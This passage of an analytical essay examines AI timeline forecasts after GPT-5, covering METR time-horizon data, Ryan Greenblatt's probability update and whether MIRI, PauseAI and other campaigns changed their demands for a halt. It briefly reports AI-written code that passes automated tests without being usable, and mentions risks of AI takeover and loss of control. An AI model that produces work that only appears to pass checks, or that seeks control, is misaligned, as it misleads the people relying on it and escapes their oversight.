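METR's time horizons test the stall claim more directly, because they have no maximum score. When GPT-5 launched, METR estimated its 50% horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* repeated the measurement with a larger set of tasks, including more long ones.

| 50% time horizon or doubling time | Original tasks | January 2026 tasks |
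|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| o3 (April 2025) | 94 minutes | 121 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The launch figures showed the horizon growing slightly faster from GPT-4 to GPT-5 than from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although Lovely thought they showed a relative slowdown. The horizon increased 33-fold over the 34 months from GPT-3 to GPT-4, doubling every 6.7 months. It then increased 27-fold over the 29 months from GPT-4 to GPT-5, doubling every 6.1 months. On the January 2026 figures, it doubled about every five months between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

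A sceptic could make a better argument from the shorter step between o3 and GPT-5. The launch figures rose from 94 to 138 minutes in sixteen weeks, a doubling time of about 200 days. That was close to METR's average of 196 days since 2019 and much slower than the recent pace. In August 2025, a reader could reasonably have thought that a burst of fast progress had ended. Even at the average rate, though, horizons would more than triple each year. By the January figures, the same step implies a doubling time of about 137 days.

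Neither set of numbers is precise enough for fine distinctions. METR's 95% interval for GPT-5 ran from 68 to 281 minutes at launch and from 117 to 480 minutes after the re-measurement. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the frontier time horizon rose from one hour to four hours during 2025, and that the original suite had only 14 tasks in that range. In the new suite, METR had human completion times for just 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the others. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains a statistical mistake, corrected in March 2026, that had inflated recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Even if the correction took the full 20% off GPT-5's 214 minutes and left GPT-4's figure unchanged, the doubling time between them would be a little over five months.

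### Test scores and usable work

METR itself published a strong reason to doubt what these scores meant. METR's *Research Update* (2025), published on 12 August, five days after the launch, described an experiment with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from earlier that year. METR gave the model 18 real tasks from two open-source software projects. The tasks had taken the projects' maintainers 1.3 hours each on average. The model's code passed the maintainers' automated tests 38% of the time, but when METR's staff reviewed 15 of the attempts by hand, they found none good enough to merge as it stood.

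Only four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and most had poor documentation or formatting. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each one, about a third of the time the whole task would have taken.

The sample is tiny, both projects have unusually high standards, and METR used a simple setup that may have limited the model's performance. In a larger, later METR study, four maintainers reviewed 296 AI contributions to three other projects and would have rejected about half of those that had passed the automated tests, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected by real developers*.

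This research lowers the estimate of what AI could do in 2025, but it does not show that progress had slowed. Suppose a model's horizon for finished, usable work is always a quarter of its measured horizon. The usable horizon would then reach any given length two doublings after the measured one, or about eleven months later if horizons double every 170 days. That delay would grow only if the ratio fell as models improved. METR saw the model it tested make decent but incomplete progress on documentation and code quality, and thought these skills might be improving at a similar pace from a lower starting point.

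The gap can be much wider outside programming. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), by one of the main researchers behind the metric, reports that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to operate a computer by looking at the screen. A hundredfold gap is between six and seven doublings, or about three years at the same rate. The paper also warns that a two-hour horizon does not mean that people can hand two-hour tasks to an AI, since some work is worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time.

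### Greenblatt's update

Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) sets out how Ryan Greenblatt revised his views after AI progress that year proved slower than he had feared. Greenblatt, who had talked to Kokotajlo about timelines that August, had thought at the start of the year that a large expansion of reinforcement learning, together with bigger training runs, might produce models with a 50% time horizon of eight hours by the time he wrote. Such models would succeed half the time at tasks that take people eight hours, but GPT-5's horizon was only a little over two hours.

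He calculated that horizons had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer record. He suspected that much of the speed-up was a one-off jump when o3 came out. For the next two years he assumed a doubling time of about 170 days, which meant the 50% horizon would reach two working weeks around the start of 2028. Two working weeks is 80 hours, about 35 times GPT-5's 2.28 hours. Growing 35-fold takes about 5.1 doublings, or roughly 870 days from August 2025.

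He cared more about a harder milestone, 80% success on tasks that take a person a month, because he thought AI might then start to speed up AI research substantially. At 170 days per doubling, this milestone was four years away. Reaching it by the start of 2028 would require a doubling every 96 days, which he gave about a 25% chance.

Greenblatt's median estimate was also that fully automating research engineering would take about two years after AI could complete one-month tasks. Automating the rest of AI research might take another three to eighteen months. Added to the first four years, these estimates give a date between late 2031 and early 2033. He concluded that full automation before 2028 would probably need a breakthrough that departed from the trend.

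His probabilities for full automation of AI research and development changed as follows. He gave cumulative figures for the start of 2029 and the start of 2033, and the other values are calculated from those by subtraction.

| Full automation arrives | His view in January 2025 | His view after GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 25% | 15% |
| 2029 to 2032 | 25% | 30% |
| 2033 or later, or never | 50% | 55% |

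Greenblatt moved half of the probability he took from the years before 2029 into the next four years. He saw a reasonable case for going further and raising the total chance by 2033, because progress in 2025 had been on trend or somewhat above it. That made him more confident that fast growth would continue and that AI had not levelled off shortly after GPT-4. But in January he had thought exceptionally fast progress quite plausible, and he decided that its absence outweighed this argument, so he lowered the total from 50% to 45%.

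The size of this update shows how much Krishnan overstated the evidence. Greenblatt's drop from 25% to 15% means he considered the events of 2025 about half as likely if automation arrives before 2029 as if it arrives later. To drop to 1%, which is closer to "effectively proven wrong", he would have had to consider them about 33 times less likely.

Greenblatt disagreed with Kokotajlo mainly about how likely growth was to accelerate. Kokotajlo gave about a 35% chance that accelerating growth would make horizons double at least twice as fast as the 170-day trend before the one-month milestone, and Greenblatt gave 10% to 15%. Greenblatt also took the slowdown argument more seriously than some of GPT-5's defenders did. Transformer argued that GPT-5's modest gains didn't indicate a slowdown, because it was not a much bigger model. Greenblatt agreed that OpenAI had probably not built it on a much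 better pretrained model, but took that choice as some evidence that OpenAI expected little from a larger one. The shortage of computing power that Altman described is another explanation, and both could be true.

### Later models

The claim that AI progress had stalled held up poorly over the following year. In January 2026, Willison wrote that the recently released GPT-5.2 from OpenAI and Claude Opus 4.5 from Anthropic felt like an inflection point, after which models could solve many harder coding problems. In February, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, and METR estimated its 50% horizon at just under 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* records a forecast from about a month earlier that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a low estimate of 15 hours. Opus 4.6 was already close to that low estimate.

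That result was also above Greenblatt's trend. At 170 days per doubling, GPT-5's re-measured horizon of 214 minutes would have grown to about seven and a half hours in six months. But Opus 4.6 did unusually well on a few tasks that METR had made public, though Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. METR found that the model's horizon fell to 7 hours 11 minutes when it excluded those tasks, which roughly matched Greenblatt's forecast. With or without the public tasks, the horizon had at least doubled in half a year.

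*METR Time Horizons* read the January re-measurement as a sign of short timelines, but still predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets. By May 2026, METR could no longer reliably test this prediction with its existing tasks. It added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its public tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

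Sacks's point about clustering is harder to judge because he was describing models that anyone could use, while the acceleration METR later found at Anthropic came largely from unreleased ones.

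## Did the Machine Intelligence Research Institute change its demand or its argument?

MIRI published detailed demands in the months before August 2025 and again that autumn, so comparing them is a good way to test whether longer forecasts and GPT-5's poor reception influenced the people who want a halt. MIRI kept asking for a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence, but its later demands were much more specific and added a ban on some AI research. Its argument about dates changed less, although its president, Nate Soares, made a remark to The Atlantic that summer that at first seems hard to reconcile with that argument.

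### The demand before August 2025

MIRI's February text, *The Problem*, asked for a worldwide ban, with an off switch as the first step. MIRI's research leadership thought human extinction was more than 90% likely without an aggressive policy response in the near term. *The Problem* argued that oversight in the United States and a few allied countries would not be enough, because superintelligence would kill everyone no matter who built it. MIRI also thought humanity would probably not survive a wait-and-see policy, because AI was developing quickly and nobody could predict the point of no return.

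MIRI also doubted that even a well-funded crash programme would identify a safe way to align superintelligence because, in its view, very few people could tell a sound proposal from a fatal one.

In May, Barnett and Scher, of MIRI's technical governance team, considered four ways the world might respond to advanced AI. They favoured having governments build an off switch and later use it for a global halt. They called the other three strategies reckless and dangerous: the US government could race to build superintelligence and take control of AI development everywhere, governments could leave private companies mostly alone, much as they did at the time, or rival states could keep progress slow by threatening to sabotage one another's projects.

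Since governments were not yet ready to halt, the team's main request was that humanity "preserve the option to halt". It left much of the off switch's design open. Its roughly 400 research questions included which computing power governments would need to monitor and what governments could control besides chips and security. The team wrote for itself, not for MIRI as a whole.

### The book

In September, Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence would cause human extinction if anyone built it with techniques and knowledge anything like today's. *Shut It Down*, part of the book's online supplement, summarises their demand as a global ban on advanced AI development "for a long period of time".

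*Chapter 13*, another page of the supplement, argued in its short answers that governments should not wait and see, because nobody knows where the critical thresholds are. It called for limits on how many advanced AI chips individuals can own and a ban on some research, since further breakthroughs might make it effectively impossible to stop people from building superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares accepted that monitoring could not last forever and that humanity would need some other way out. One possibility they raised was making people smarter, which could help solve alignment.

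### The draft agreement of November

In November, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) set out the ban as a treaty of fifteen articles, with a long commentary. All four authors, including Barnett, belonged to the technical governance team. The United States and China would lead the coalition and would at first be the only members of its Executive Council, which would need consensus to act. The coalition would then try to bring in every other country.

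The agreement limits the total computation a developer may use to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that predates the agreement | Ban |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it in advance, and developers may use only approved techniques |
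| Less than 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |

The upper limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is below what developers were already using to train models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and between 50 and 100 existing models had passed the limit. People could keep using those models, but nobody could train a new one at that scale without a special exemption.

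To enforce the limits, governments would track AI chips. Owners of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, would have 120 days to move it into a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP. Performing 10²⁴ would take nearly two years, so someone with a small private cluster could in principle train a forbidden model, but only very slowly.

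A limit on computing power would weaken over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²², the level at which monitoring starts, after about 4.2 years. After twenty years it would take about 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, less than a second's work for one H100. The trend may well not last that long, but a halt meant to last decades has to allow for it. The agreement therefore also restricts research that would make general AI systems more capable or cheaper to train, and work on more efficient AI chips, which would be easier to hide.

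A state that suspects another of cheating could file a complaint under the agreement. The accused state would have 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain itself. The council could then approve an inspection or call for sanctions. As a last resort, Article XII lets a member use cyberattacks, seize chips or destroy AI hardware by military force, even in a country that never joined. The other members promise not to treat a proportionate strike as an act of aggression. The council is supposed to review every strike, but because it needs consensus, the United States or China could apparently block a finding against itself.

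Yudkowsky had already asked in 2023 for states to be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. Scher and colleagues added conditions for using force and cited precedents, including the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025.

Article XV gives the agreement no expiry date, as with the Chemical Weapons Convention, but countries could lift the ban once alignment researchers had years of successes, experts agreed that the researchers' methods worked, and strong controls on misuse were in place. Scher and colleagues expected that this might take decades. They thought a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. A country could leave after giving 12 months' notice, but it would have to hand over its large chip clusters or permanently disable them.

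They also considered the objection that AI could soon do alignment research, so a short pause would be enough. They replied that the first AGI systems might not be able to solve the problem quickly, and that people might not be able to align or control those systems. The objection concerns A, the time that alignment needs in the in-time argument, and by rejecting it they kept their estimate of A at decades.

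### The documents compared

The next table compares *The Problem* (February), the research agenda (May), the book and its supplement (September), and the draft agreement (November).

| | February | May | September | November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What stops | Progress toward superintelligence | Development and deployment of frontier AI | Advanced AI development and some research | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP and research toward superintelligence |
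| When | Off switch now, halt "sufficiently soon" | Off switch now, halt once governments are willing | Soon | Confidence-building now, ban once governments are willing |
| Who takes part | The whole world | The whole world | The whole world | The United States and China first, then as many countries as possible |
| Enforcement | Hardware tracking and monitored sites | Mainly control of AI chips, with the design left open | Limits on chips, and monitoring | Chip tracking, inspections, sanctions, and force as a last resort |
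| How long | Until superintelligence can be made alignable, perhaps generations | Until there is justified confidence, perhaps decades | A long period | No expiry date, perhaps decades |
| When superintelligence might arrive | Possibly within a year or two, and probably within two decades | The 2020s or 2030s | Perhaps tomorrow, perhaps in ten years | Hard to predict, possibly soon |

The research ban is the clearest addition. In 2023, Yudkowsky wanted to lower the cap on computing power as algorithms improved. By autumn 2025, he and his colleagues wanted to stop much of that improvement. Scher and colleagues justified the ban by citing the threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, and they worried that a single breakthrough could do much more damage than the average trend. Both reasons assume that rapid progress will continue unless governments stop it. Anyone who had concluded from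 GPT-5 that AI was stalling would have had less reason to add a research ban.

In another respect, the November text is milder than the one from May. Barnett and Scher had described a moratorium on developing and deploying frontier systems, while the agreement lets people keep using existing models. The four authors called this the more permissive choice and said it tried to balance costs and benefits. They did not justify it by saying there was more time.

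The emphasis also moved from the off switch to the ban, though the practical difference is small. Scher and colleagues sketched a possible path in six stages, beginning with a joint declaration by the American and Chinese leaders and early work on tracking chips. The ban comes only in the fourth stage, after stages that would build much of what Barnett and Scher had called an off switch.

None of these changes looks like a response to longer timelines. Scher and colleagues began their paper with the book's argument and a public statement from that autumn, in which tens of thousands of people called for a prohibition on superintelligence. They wrote that their agreement showed what such a prohibition could look like in practice. The book and the statement are a better explanation than the forecasts for why MIRI published a treaty in November.

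The paper does argue differently from *The Problem*. In February, MIRI had told its readers that extinction was more than 90% likely. In November, Scher and colleagues argued mostly from a 10% chance, which they said many experts accept, and pointed out that governments strictly regulate the nuclear industry for risks hundreds of times less likely. They also wrote that a halt would help with unemployment, misuse and instability between states, so people who do not fear misaligned AI might support it. Barnett and Scher had already recommended the off switch on similar grounds in May. People proposing a treaty to governments have an obvious reason to avoid a premise that few officials share, and the paper does not connect the lower figure to the forecasts.

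### Szilard's letter

In *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page of their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish easy predictions from hard ones. Their example is the physicist Leo Szilard, who wrote a letter in 1939 warning the United States about nuclear weapons. Szilard could see that a nuclear chain reaction was possible and would be important, but he could not have predicted that the first test would come six years later. Yudkowsky and Soares think superintelligence is a similar case, and they claim to know only that it would be lethal, not when it will be developed.

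Their argument for acting now has three further steps:

1. Not knowing when a technology will arrive is different from knowing that it is far away.
2. Nobody may know the date until it is too late for governments to act.
3. So governments must act without a date, or they will not act at all.

They support the second step with an example from aviation. In 1903 the New York Times suggested that a flying machine would take one million to ten million years to develop, and the Wright brothers flew about two months later.

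This is a good answer to someone who wants a firm date before supporting a treaty, and it explains why a forecaster's move from 2028 to 2030 would not trouble MIRI. But it cannot by itself show that the time to act is now. Nobody knew in 1970 when superintelligence would arrive, so the same three steps would have supported a ban on AI research then. Szilard thought of the chain reaction in 1933, but he warned the government only after scientists had discovered nuclear fission, which gave him a reason to act at that point. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise need evidence that dangerous AI could arrive in roughly the time it takes to negotiate and enforce a ban.

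### The forecasts MIRI cited

They found some of that evidence in past forecasts. In 2021, users of the forecasting website Metaculus expected the first truly general AI in 2049. Their forecast moved to 2037 a year later and to 2033 in 2023. Superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments, had given only a 2.3% chance that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems reached it in July 2025.

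All these examples point the same way, and the page does not mention that Lifland and Kokotajlo lengthened their timelines that summer. Yudkowsky and Soares must have written or edited it after the Olympiad result, and Kokotajlo's August revision may have come too late for them to include, but the page stayed one-sided.

How much this matters depends on which of their claims is being tested. A forecast's move in either direction supports the claim that nobody can predict the date. Kokotajlo's dates, which moved later in 2025 and earlier in 2026, would be a good example. But Yudkowsky and Soares also wrote that experts keep being surprised by how *fast* AI progresses. The longer forecasts of 2025 are fairly weak evidence against that, since the Metaculus date had moved sixteen years earlier in two years, while Lifland's July revision moved his date two years later.

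The November paper has the same gap. Scher and colleagues called the rate of progress "volatile and uncertain" and wrote that timelines to superintelligence might be short. For the point at which AI can automate AI research, they reported expert medians from 2028 to 2033, citing the forecast that Lifland and Jurkovic had published with *AI 2027* in April. They last consulted that forecast on 10 October, after both Lifland and Kokotajlo had moved their dates, but they cited none of the revisions. They had been in touch with Kokotajlo, whom they thanked for comments on an earlier version.

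An update would hardly have changed the sentence, because even the two forecasters' January 2026 dates for an Automated Coder, late 2029 and early 2032, fall within the old range. The citation is less careful about the milestone, since Lifland and Jurkovic had forecast a superhuman coder, an earlier step than the automation of AI research as a whole.

### "We've run out of time"

Soares sounded much more certain in The Atlantic, telling its reporter, "We've run out of time" (Wong, 2025, *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*). If nobody knows when superintelligence will arrive, how could he know that time has run out?

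In Wong's paraphrase of the rest of the remark, Soares meant that there was no time left to put sufficient technological safeguards in place because the industry was moving too fast. This repeats the in-time argument that if alignment needs far longer than the time left, the safeguards will be late whatever the exact date is. MIRI had made the same comparison in February.

On this reading, Soares had given up on safeguards but not on a ban. He told Wong that it is silly to talk about seat belts when a car is heading for a cliff. Wong thought people like Soares were "tilting closer and closer to a sort of fatalism", but Yudkowsky and Soares answered no in their supplement when asked whether the situation was hopeless.

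Even so, the remark depends on a rough idea of when superintelligence will arrive. If it were sixty years away, researchers might still have time to build the safeguards. Wong also reported Soares saying that he was not saving for retirement because he did not expect the world to be around. Soares was therefore fairly confident that the danger would arrive within his working life, even if he claimed not to know the year or perhaps the decade. He was still less specific than Max Tegmark, who gave Wong a figure of two years.

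Wong's article appeared on 21 August 2025, two weeks after GPT-5, but his interview with Soares probably took place before the launch. Wong wrote that Soares had made the comment about retirement "earlier this summer" and that GPT-5 had launched "earlier this month". He did not date the remark about running out of time, and he may have spoken to Soares more than once, so the order is not certain. If Soares made that remark before the launch, it reflects his starting position and is not evidence of how he reacted to GPT-5.

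Wong discussed the new evidence, reporting that GPT-5 could not reliably count the letter B in "blueberry" and that Kokotajlo and Lifland had told him they now expected superintelligence later. He followed this with a comment from Deborah Raji, a computer scientist who thinks today's flawed systems are the real danger, and not with a reply from Soares.

Soares was still arguing with the same urgency seven weeks after GPT-5's launch, at least as NPR summarised him. According to a photo caption in an NPR report that Michigan Public (2025) carried on 24 September, he says time is running out to stop a superhuman AI from wiping out humanity. This sounds milder than his words in The Atlantic because it is about stopping AI, which he still thought possible, rather than technical safeguards, for which he thought it was already too late.

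### GPT-5 and the forecasts of 2026

MIRI's November paper mentions GPT-5 in a footnote on how many people inspectors might have to track. OpenAI's announcement of the model listed 470 contributors, and Scher and colleagues used this number to estimate that about 5,000 researchers work at the top AI companies. They did not treat the model's reception as a reason to revise their proposal. This is weak evidence about what MIRI's staff thought of GPT-5, because a draft treaty would not usually discuss a product launch.

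Soares already opposed building superintelligence when many forecasters thought it was decades away, which suggests that his view depends little on short forecasts. In Bloomberg Law's *The AI Doomers Are Losing the Argument*, he recalls that some of OpenAI's founders once asked him how to build safe superintelligence, and that he told them they should not be doing it. The people who left OpenAI to start Anthropic later asked the same question and got the same answer. OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021, when Metaculus users expected general AI in 2049 and Lifland expected it around 2060.

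But this is his own recollection, and advising a few founders is a much smaller step than asking states to enforce a worldwide halt. MIRI asked for that only after GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff. Shorter timelines may have helped turn a private objection into a public campaign, even if the objection did not depend on them.

There is less evidence from 2026. That year, the host of the podcast episode *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* introduced Soares as someone who "didn't move on" when the public lost interest in the subject, and repeated the book's claim that the present path will almost certainly end in extinction. This is an interviewer's summary, not a new statement from MIRI, and it does not show whether the shorter forecasts of 2026 changed Soares's argument.

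## Did PauseAI and the other public campaigns change theirs?

In April 2025, a few days after *AI 2027* came out, Holly Elmore, the head of PauseAI US, told people worried about AI to spend less time on timelines. In *Enough about AI timelines* (Elmore, 2025), she argued that a good plan should work whether AI develops faster or slower than forecasters expect. Kokotajlo and Lifland made most of their forecast revisions later, so her post shows what one leading halt advocate thought of forecasts before they became awkward for her side.

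### Elmore's argument

Elmore thought people in her field had known for at least two years that the risk of an AI catastrophe was too high and too close, and that they should therefore work on solutions. Hers was an indefinite pause on frontier development until it was safe to continue. A forecast is useful if it changes what someone does, but she thought most updates would not affect anyone who already had a strong plan. She considered a plan too fragile if it had to change with every new model. She advised her readers to "Pick a timeline-robust intervention".

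She also thought people misused forecasts by treating the median as a deadline. Some had dropped projects that might have had their greatest effect around 2029, then spent months looking for something faster that turned out to be worse. If AGI has a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and a 60% chance by the end of 2029, a campaign that takes effect at the end of 2027 has an 80% chance of being in time, and one that takes effect two years later has a 40% chance. The slower campaign is the better choice if it would do more than twice as much good.

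Elmore also complained that forecasting attracted people because it felt like a game with a right answer, and that forecasters no longer agreed on which event they were predicting. In her view, AI was "basically already" at AGI. She said dates also frightened newcomers without giving them guidance on what to do. But she thought some forecasts could help with planning and outreach, and named *AI 2027* as an example.

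Her argument holds up better under small forecast revisions than large ones, because it starts from a risk that is "too close" and so depends partly on timing. Her example of a robust demand was a pause that still makes sense if AI develops faster than expected. Slower development is a harder test, because it gives officials a reason to wait.

A commenter replied that Elmore was wrong about who needed forecasts. People who have followed AI for years may expect frightening capabilities within the decade, the commenter argued, but most people do not, including many whose decisions matter most. The commenter said that forecasts with an empirical basis had already drawn the attention of people in government who could have worked on many other problems, and that forecasting models sometimes gave later dates than people heard at AI companies and Bay Area house parties. Elmore answered that dates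 create panic and tempt people to argue about the forecast instead of facing the evidence behind it.

Later events gave some support to both of them. Vice President J. D. Vance said he had read *AI 2027*, according to *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, and a warning without a detailed scenario might never have reached him. But after GPT-5, Sacks and Krishnan used the predictions of rapid progress to dismiss the people who had made them, and in January 2026 newspapers reported a revised date as a postponement of doom.

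### Pause advocates who used near dates

Other supporters of a pause opened their case with the shortage of time. A 2024 essay on whether a pause was feasible listed it first among six reasons. Its author quoted Altman's estimate that AGI might be four or five years away, and a prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of even odds that it would arrive within a year or two.

The essay's calculation needed much less than that. The author multiplied a 10% chance of AGI within five years by a 90% chance that alignment would not be ready, to get a 9% chance of misaligned AGI. In January 2026, when Kokotajlo's forecast was at its longest, he still gave about a 50% chance of AGI within five years, so an advocate could have accepted his new date and kept the essay's conclusion.

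Max Tegmark made a bolder claim in the same Atlantic article, which came out two weeks after GPT-5. He said, "We're two years away from something we could lose control over", and complained that AI companies still had no plan to prevent this. He may have given the interview before GPT-5's release, and an AI that people could lose control over might come well before superintelligence. Even so, if no such system exists by the end of August 2027, two years after the article's publication, opponents will be able to hold the prediction against him, a kind of criticism that Elmore had avoided.

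### PauseAI

PauseAI, which is separate from Elmore's PauseAI US and has different leaders, removed GPT-4 from its main demand too early for the edit to be a response to GPT-5. On 9 October 2024, its proposal asked for a pause on training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control (PauseAI, 2024). By 4 February 2025, six months before GPT-5 came out, the proposal asked for a "temporary pause" on training "the most powerful general AI systems" (PauseAI, 2025).

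PauseAI's proposed limit hardly changed. In both versions, PauseAI wanted to stop the training of any general model with more than 10¹² parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) or more than 10²⁵ FLOP of training, unless its developers could guarantee its safety. The October version also covered any model that developers expected to be more capable than GPT-4. In February, PauseAI replaced that criterion with an expected score on MMLU (a test of general knowledge) above 86%, which was GPT-4's score.

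The February version was also more urgent. In October, PauseAI had wanted every member of the United Nations to sign a treaty. In February, it wrote that treaties normally take years to make, "and we may not have that time", and called for a faster process that no single country could veto.

Other parts of the proposal assumed a much longer effort. PauseAI expected training costs to keep falling until someone could train a potentially superintelligent model for a few thousand dollars. In both versions, it therefore suggested that governments consider limits on publishing more efficient training methods and on improving computer hardware. It had suggested these restrictions at least a year before MIRI's draft treaty. PauseAI also accepted that alignment might be unsolvable, in which case its temporary pause would never end.

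Campaigners still demanded a pause after the forecasts had lengthened. In February 2026, PauseAI called a demonstration in Brussels to ask the European Union to start negotiating a global treaty to pause frontier AI. Marchers in London demanded that the heads of AI companies publicly back a pause. A copy of the proposal that the website AI for Less Suffering captured on 19 April 2026 still contains the argument for a global pause, though it is weaker evidence than the protests.

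In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* (2026), Da Rui and Fournes restated the demand as a pause on advanced general-purpose AI, ultimately secured by a binding treaty. They called the pause "an instrument, not our end goal" and wrote that they would support a better way of preventing catastrophe if one emerged. They still called for a pause because, in their view, a movement needs one clear demand.

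They claimed that PauseAI could build enough political support in "a wide range of plausible timelines". Their plan depends more on public events than on forecasts. They expect some shock to create a brief opportunity for political action, and they want to have an organised movement in place before that happens. A later date for AGI would give them more time to prepare, but it might also make people less willing to join.

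### Stop AI and the hunger strikes

Stop AI wants a permanent ban on AGI, so it has less reason than PauseAI to care about forecasts. Stop AI (2025) argued in a press release on 24 July 2025, two weeks before GPT-5 was released, that no experiment could show that an AI smarter than all of humanity would stay safe forever, and that nobody should build one. If safety research can never succeed, A in the in-time argument is infinite and no value of T can make development safe.

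But Stop AI argued that people should protest now because AGI might be near. It wrote that the danger "might well be imminent", said o3 was potentially AGI, and reported that Altman had alluded to achieving AGI in 2025. It also cited Hinton's estimate of a 50% chance that AI would try to take over within five to twenty years.

A September 2025 copy of the Stop AI proposal contains the same permanent ban. Stop AI also wanted governments to destroy every existing model as capable as GPT-4, starting with any that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. It then proposed lowering the limit to 10¹² FLOP. The lower limit would outlaw almost every neural network, because a single H100 chip performs that many operations in about a thousandth of a second. Stop AI seems to have confused an amount of computation with a speed, since it compared the limit with the speed of IBM's 2011 Watson computer.

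In the same proposal, Stop AI anticipated criticism over a failed prediction. It admitted that AGI might not arrive in the next year or two, and wrote that if five years went by without it, "that is fine", while preparing for a late arrival and being wrong would be fatal. This is a reason to take a small chance of early AGI seriously, but Stop AI overlooks the harm a false alarm could do. A ban would delay any benefits of AI, and a movement that is repeatedly wrong about dates may find it harder to recruit people.

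A short timeline may persuade people to join a campaign, but it also leaves little time to recruit enough of them. Stop AI hopes to win by bringing 3.5% of the population into active, peaceful protest, a threshold it took from a study of campaigns against governments. *One year of PauseAI UK* reports that attendance at the group's protests had roughly doubled every seven months. At that rate, a march of 300 people would take about seven and a half years to grow to roughly 2.4 million, or 3.5% of the British population.

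In September 2025, Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of Stop AI, went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. He wrote in *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy* that he was there "because we are in an emergency". He first cited the harm AI was already doing and expert warnings that more powerful systems could destroy life on Earth. According to The San Francisco Standard (2025), he demanded, among other things, that Anthropic stop endangering lives by developing AI and use its resources to halt the global race through international negotiations.

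Michaël Trazzi joined him with a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office, and used the same words about an emergency in *Hunger strike 2, this time in front of DeepMind*. Trazzi's demand was milder. Particle's *Hunger Strikes at Anthropic and DeepMind Push for Coordinated Pause* reported that he asked Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, to promise not to release new frontier models if rival companies made similar promises. That promise alone would not stop DeepMind from training stronger models for its own use.

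Both men were still speaking of an emergency a month after GPT-5's disappointing launch. Longer timelines are probably not why their demands differ from Stop AI's permanent ban. They were addressing companies, which can stop their own work and press for negotiations but cannot ban AGI. Trazzi's condition also meets the usual objection that a company would only lose ground by stopping alone.

### ControlAI

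ControlAI has been briefing British lawmakers on the risk of extinction from superintelligence since November 2024. Lawmakers who support ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* agree that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security. They ask the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems, which falls short of halting AI development.

*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* counts 125 signatories to ControlAI's statement, from several parties, in the sixteen months after December 2024. ControlAI also led two debates in the House of Lords and a cross-party amendment to a government bill in March 2026. The campaign began before GPT-5 and continued well after it, so ControlAI was probably asking for regulation throughout, unless it changed the statement's wording.

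ControlAI's leaders want more than regulation. In December 2025, its founder, Andrea Miotti, said that countries should "prohibit the development of superintelligence", according to California Insider's *More Than 100 UK Lawmakers Back Call for Regulations on Advanced AI*. By April 2026, a version of the group's *Campaign Statement* for other countries called on Canada to negotiate an international regime to prohibit superintelligent AI.

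ControlAI's British and Canadian requests probably differ because it asks different governments for different things, though their order could suggest that it hardened its position as timelines shortened again. The British government had already promised binding regulation, so lawmakers there could sign without taking up a new cause. In both countries, ControlAI bases its argument on national security and the risk of extinction, and the argument doesn't depend on a particular year.

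### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute made the largest change. On 22 October 2025, Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that the two men had joined a group of public figures organised by the institute, along with Steve Bannon, a former aide to President Trump. People who sign the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until two conditions hold:

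1. There is broad scientific consensus that developers will do it safely and controllably.
2. There is strong public buy-in.

The new demand is narrower than the six-month pause the Future of Life Institute sought in 2023, since companies could keep building stronger AI as long as it was not superintelligent. But the ban would last longer, because neither condition for lifting it has a date.

The second condition would keep the ban in place until the public agreed to superintelligence, even if researchers solved alignment. A forecast that researchers will have more time does nothing to satisfy that condition.

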